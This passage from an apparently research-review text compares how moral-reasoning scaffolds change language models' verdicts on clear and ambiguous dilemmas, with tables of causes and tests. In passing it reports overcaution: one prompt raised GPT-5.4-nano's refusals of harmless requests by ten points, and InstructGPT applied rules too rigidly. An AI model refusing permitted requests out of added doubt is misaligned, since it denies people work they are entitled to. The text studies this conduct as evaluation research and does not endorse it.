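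| Model | Clear-cut cases | Ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +0.6 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | +2.8 | −6.0 |
| Gemma3-4B | +0.2 | −11.8 |

In Malay, the grounds lowered Gemma's accuracy on ambiguous cases from 66.5% to 41.9% but raised its accuracy on clear-cut cases by nine points, as the model became more likely to pick a side. In Spanish, its accuracy on ambiguous cases fell from 43.3% to 21.9%, while its accuracy on clear-cut cases barely changed. The grounds had the opposite effect on Qwen3-8B on the English dataset MoCa, where it became better at ambiguous cases and worse at clear ones.

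A prompt that specifies the moral theory forces commitment more directly, which may be why it eliminated the seven-point gain from structured reasoning in Huang, Kwak and An's experiment. On trolley problems, Ding and colleagues found the most conflicts between explanation and answer under deontology. They recommend using a deontological prompt only alongside a check for these conflicts, which also seems sensible for "my favorite theory" when deontology is the favorite.

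### Bad inputs and misplaced doubt

A scaffold can make answers worse because of its inputs, even when the model follows its steps correctly. The values prompt in *ProMoral-Bench* named one guiding value, conformity. When Thomas and colleagues replaced it with self-direction, Claude's accuracy on *Scruples* fell from 60.7% to 54.1%, slightly below its 54.6% with the question alone. The main test of this prompt used only 150 stories for Claude, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the choice of value may have determined whether the scaffold helped. Expected choiceworthiness has many more inputs, and in the extreme case, known as fanaticism, one bad score determines the verdict.

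Bad inputs can also go unnoticed. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* acknowledges that the data behind its utilitarian, deontological and virtue models didn't precisely match those theories. The combined system still outperformed each model alone on everyday morality. Badly represented theories can agree on the right answer to easy questions, so high accuracy on those questions doesn't show that the scores reflect the theories they are labeled with.

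Added doubt makes answers worse mainly when the case is clear. The five-section prompt from Cooper and Velásquez raised GPT-5.4-nano's refusals of harmless requests by ten percentage points, but also raised its refusals of unsafe requests from 51% to 68%. The model became more cautious overall, and whether that is worse depends on how many requests of each kind it receives.

More doubt can also improve answers if the model starts out too rigid. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), Jin and colleagues' study of rule-breaking, found that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, applied rules too conservatively. Leading it through a series of explicit questions made it more willing to allow exceptions and raised its F1 score by 10.5 points, to 64.5. The same questions would help a current model less if it already makes sensible exceptions, and would be more likely to make its answers worse.

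### Telling the causes apart

The same wrong verdict can have several causes, and each needs a different test.

| Cause | Where researchers have found it | Models | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long chains | Short everyday scenarios, blame stories, pictures of everyday conduct | Four large models of 2025; image models with 8–9 billion parameters | Ask for a verdict at several points in the reasoning |
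| Unused steps | Long dilemmas judged from a character's point of view | Qwen3-4B | Change a step's output and see whether the verdict responds |
| Forced commitment | Character dilemmas with "ambiguous" as the answer; trolley problems under deontology | Small open models, especially Gemma3-4B; 14 models of 2024–2025 on trolley problems | Allow "ambiguous" and score those cases separately |
| Bad inputs | Blame stories, when the named value changed | Claude Sonnet 4 | Supply fixed values, credences or scores |
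| Added doubt in clear cases | Harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones | GPT-5.4-nano | Include clear cases and count refusals |

The evidence on long chains comes mostly from questions about everyday conduct and includes no trolley problems. The evidence on unused steps comes from 60 answers by one small model. Larger models may follow a procedure more faithfully, in which case bad inputs would affect their verdicts more.

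A moral parliament could have several of these problems at once. Its debate is a long chain, its delegates may write speeches that never affect the vote, and they may conform to a verdict their theories don't support. Cutting the debate from six rounds to two might help with the first problem, but it wouldn't correct a Kantian delegate's scores if they were wrong from the start.
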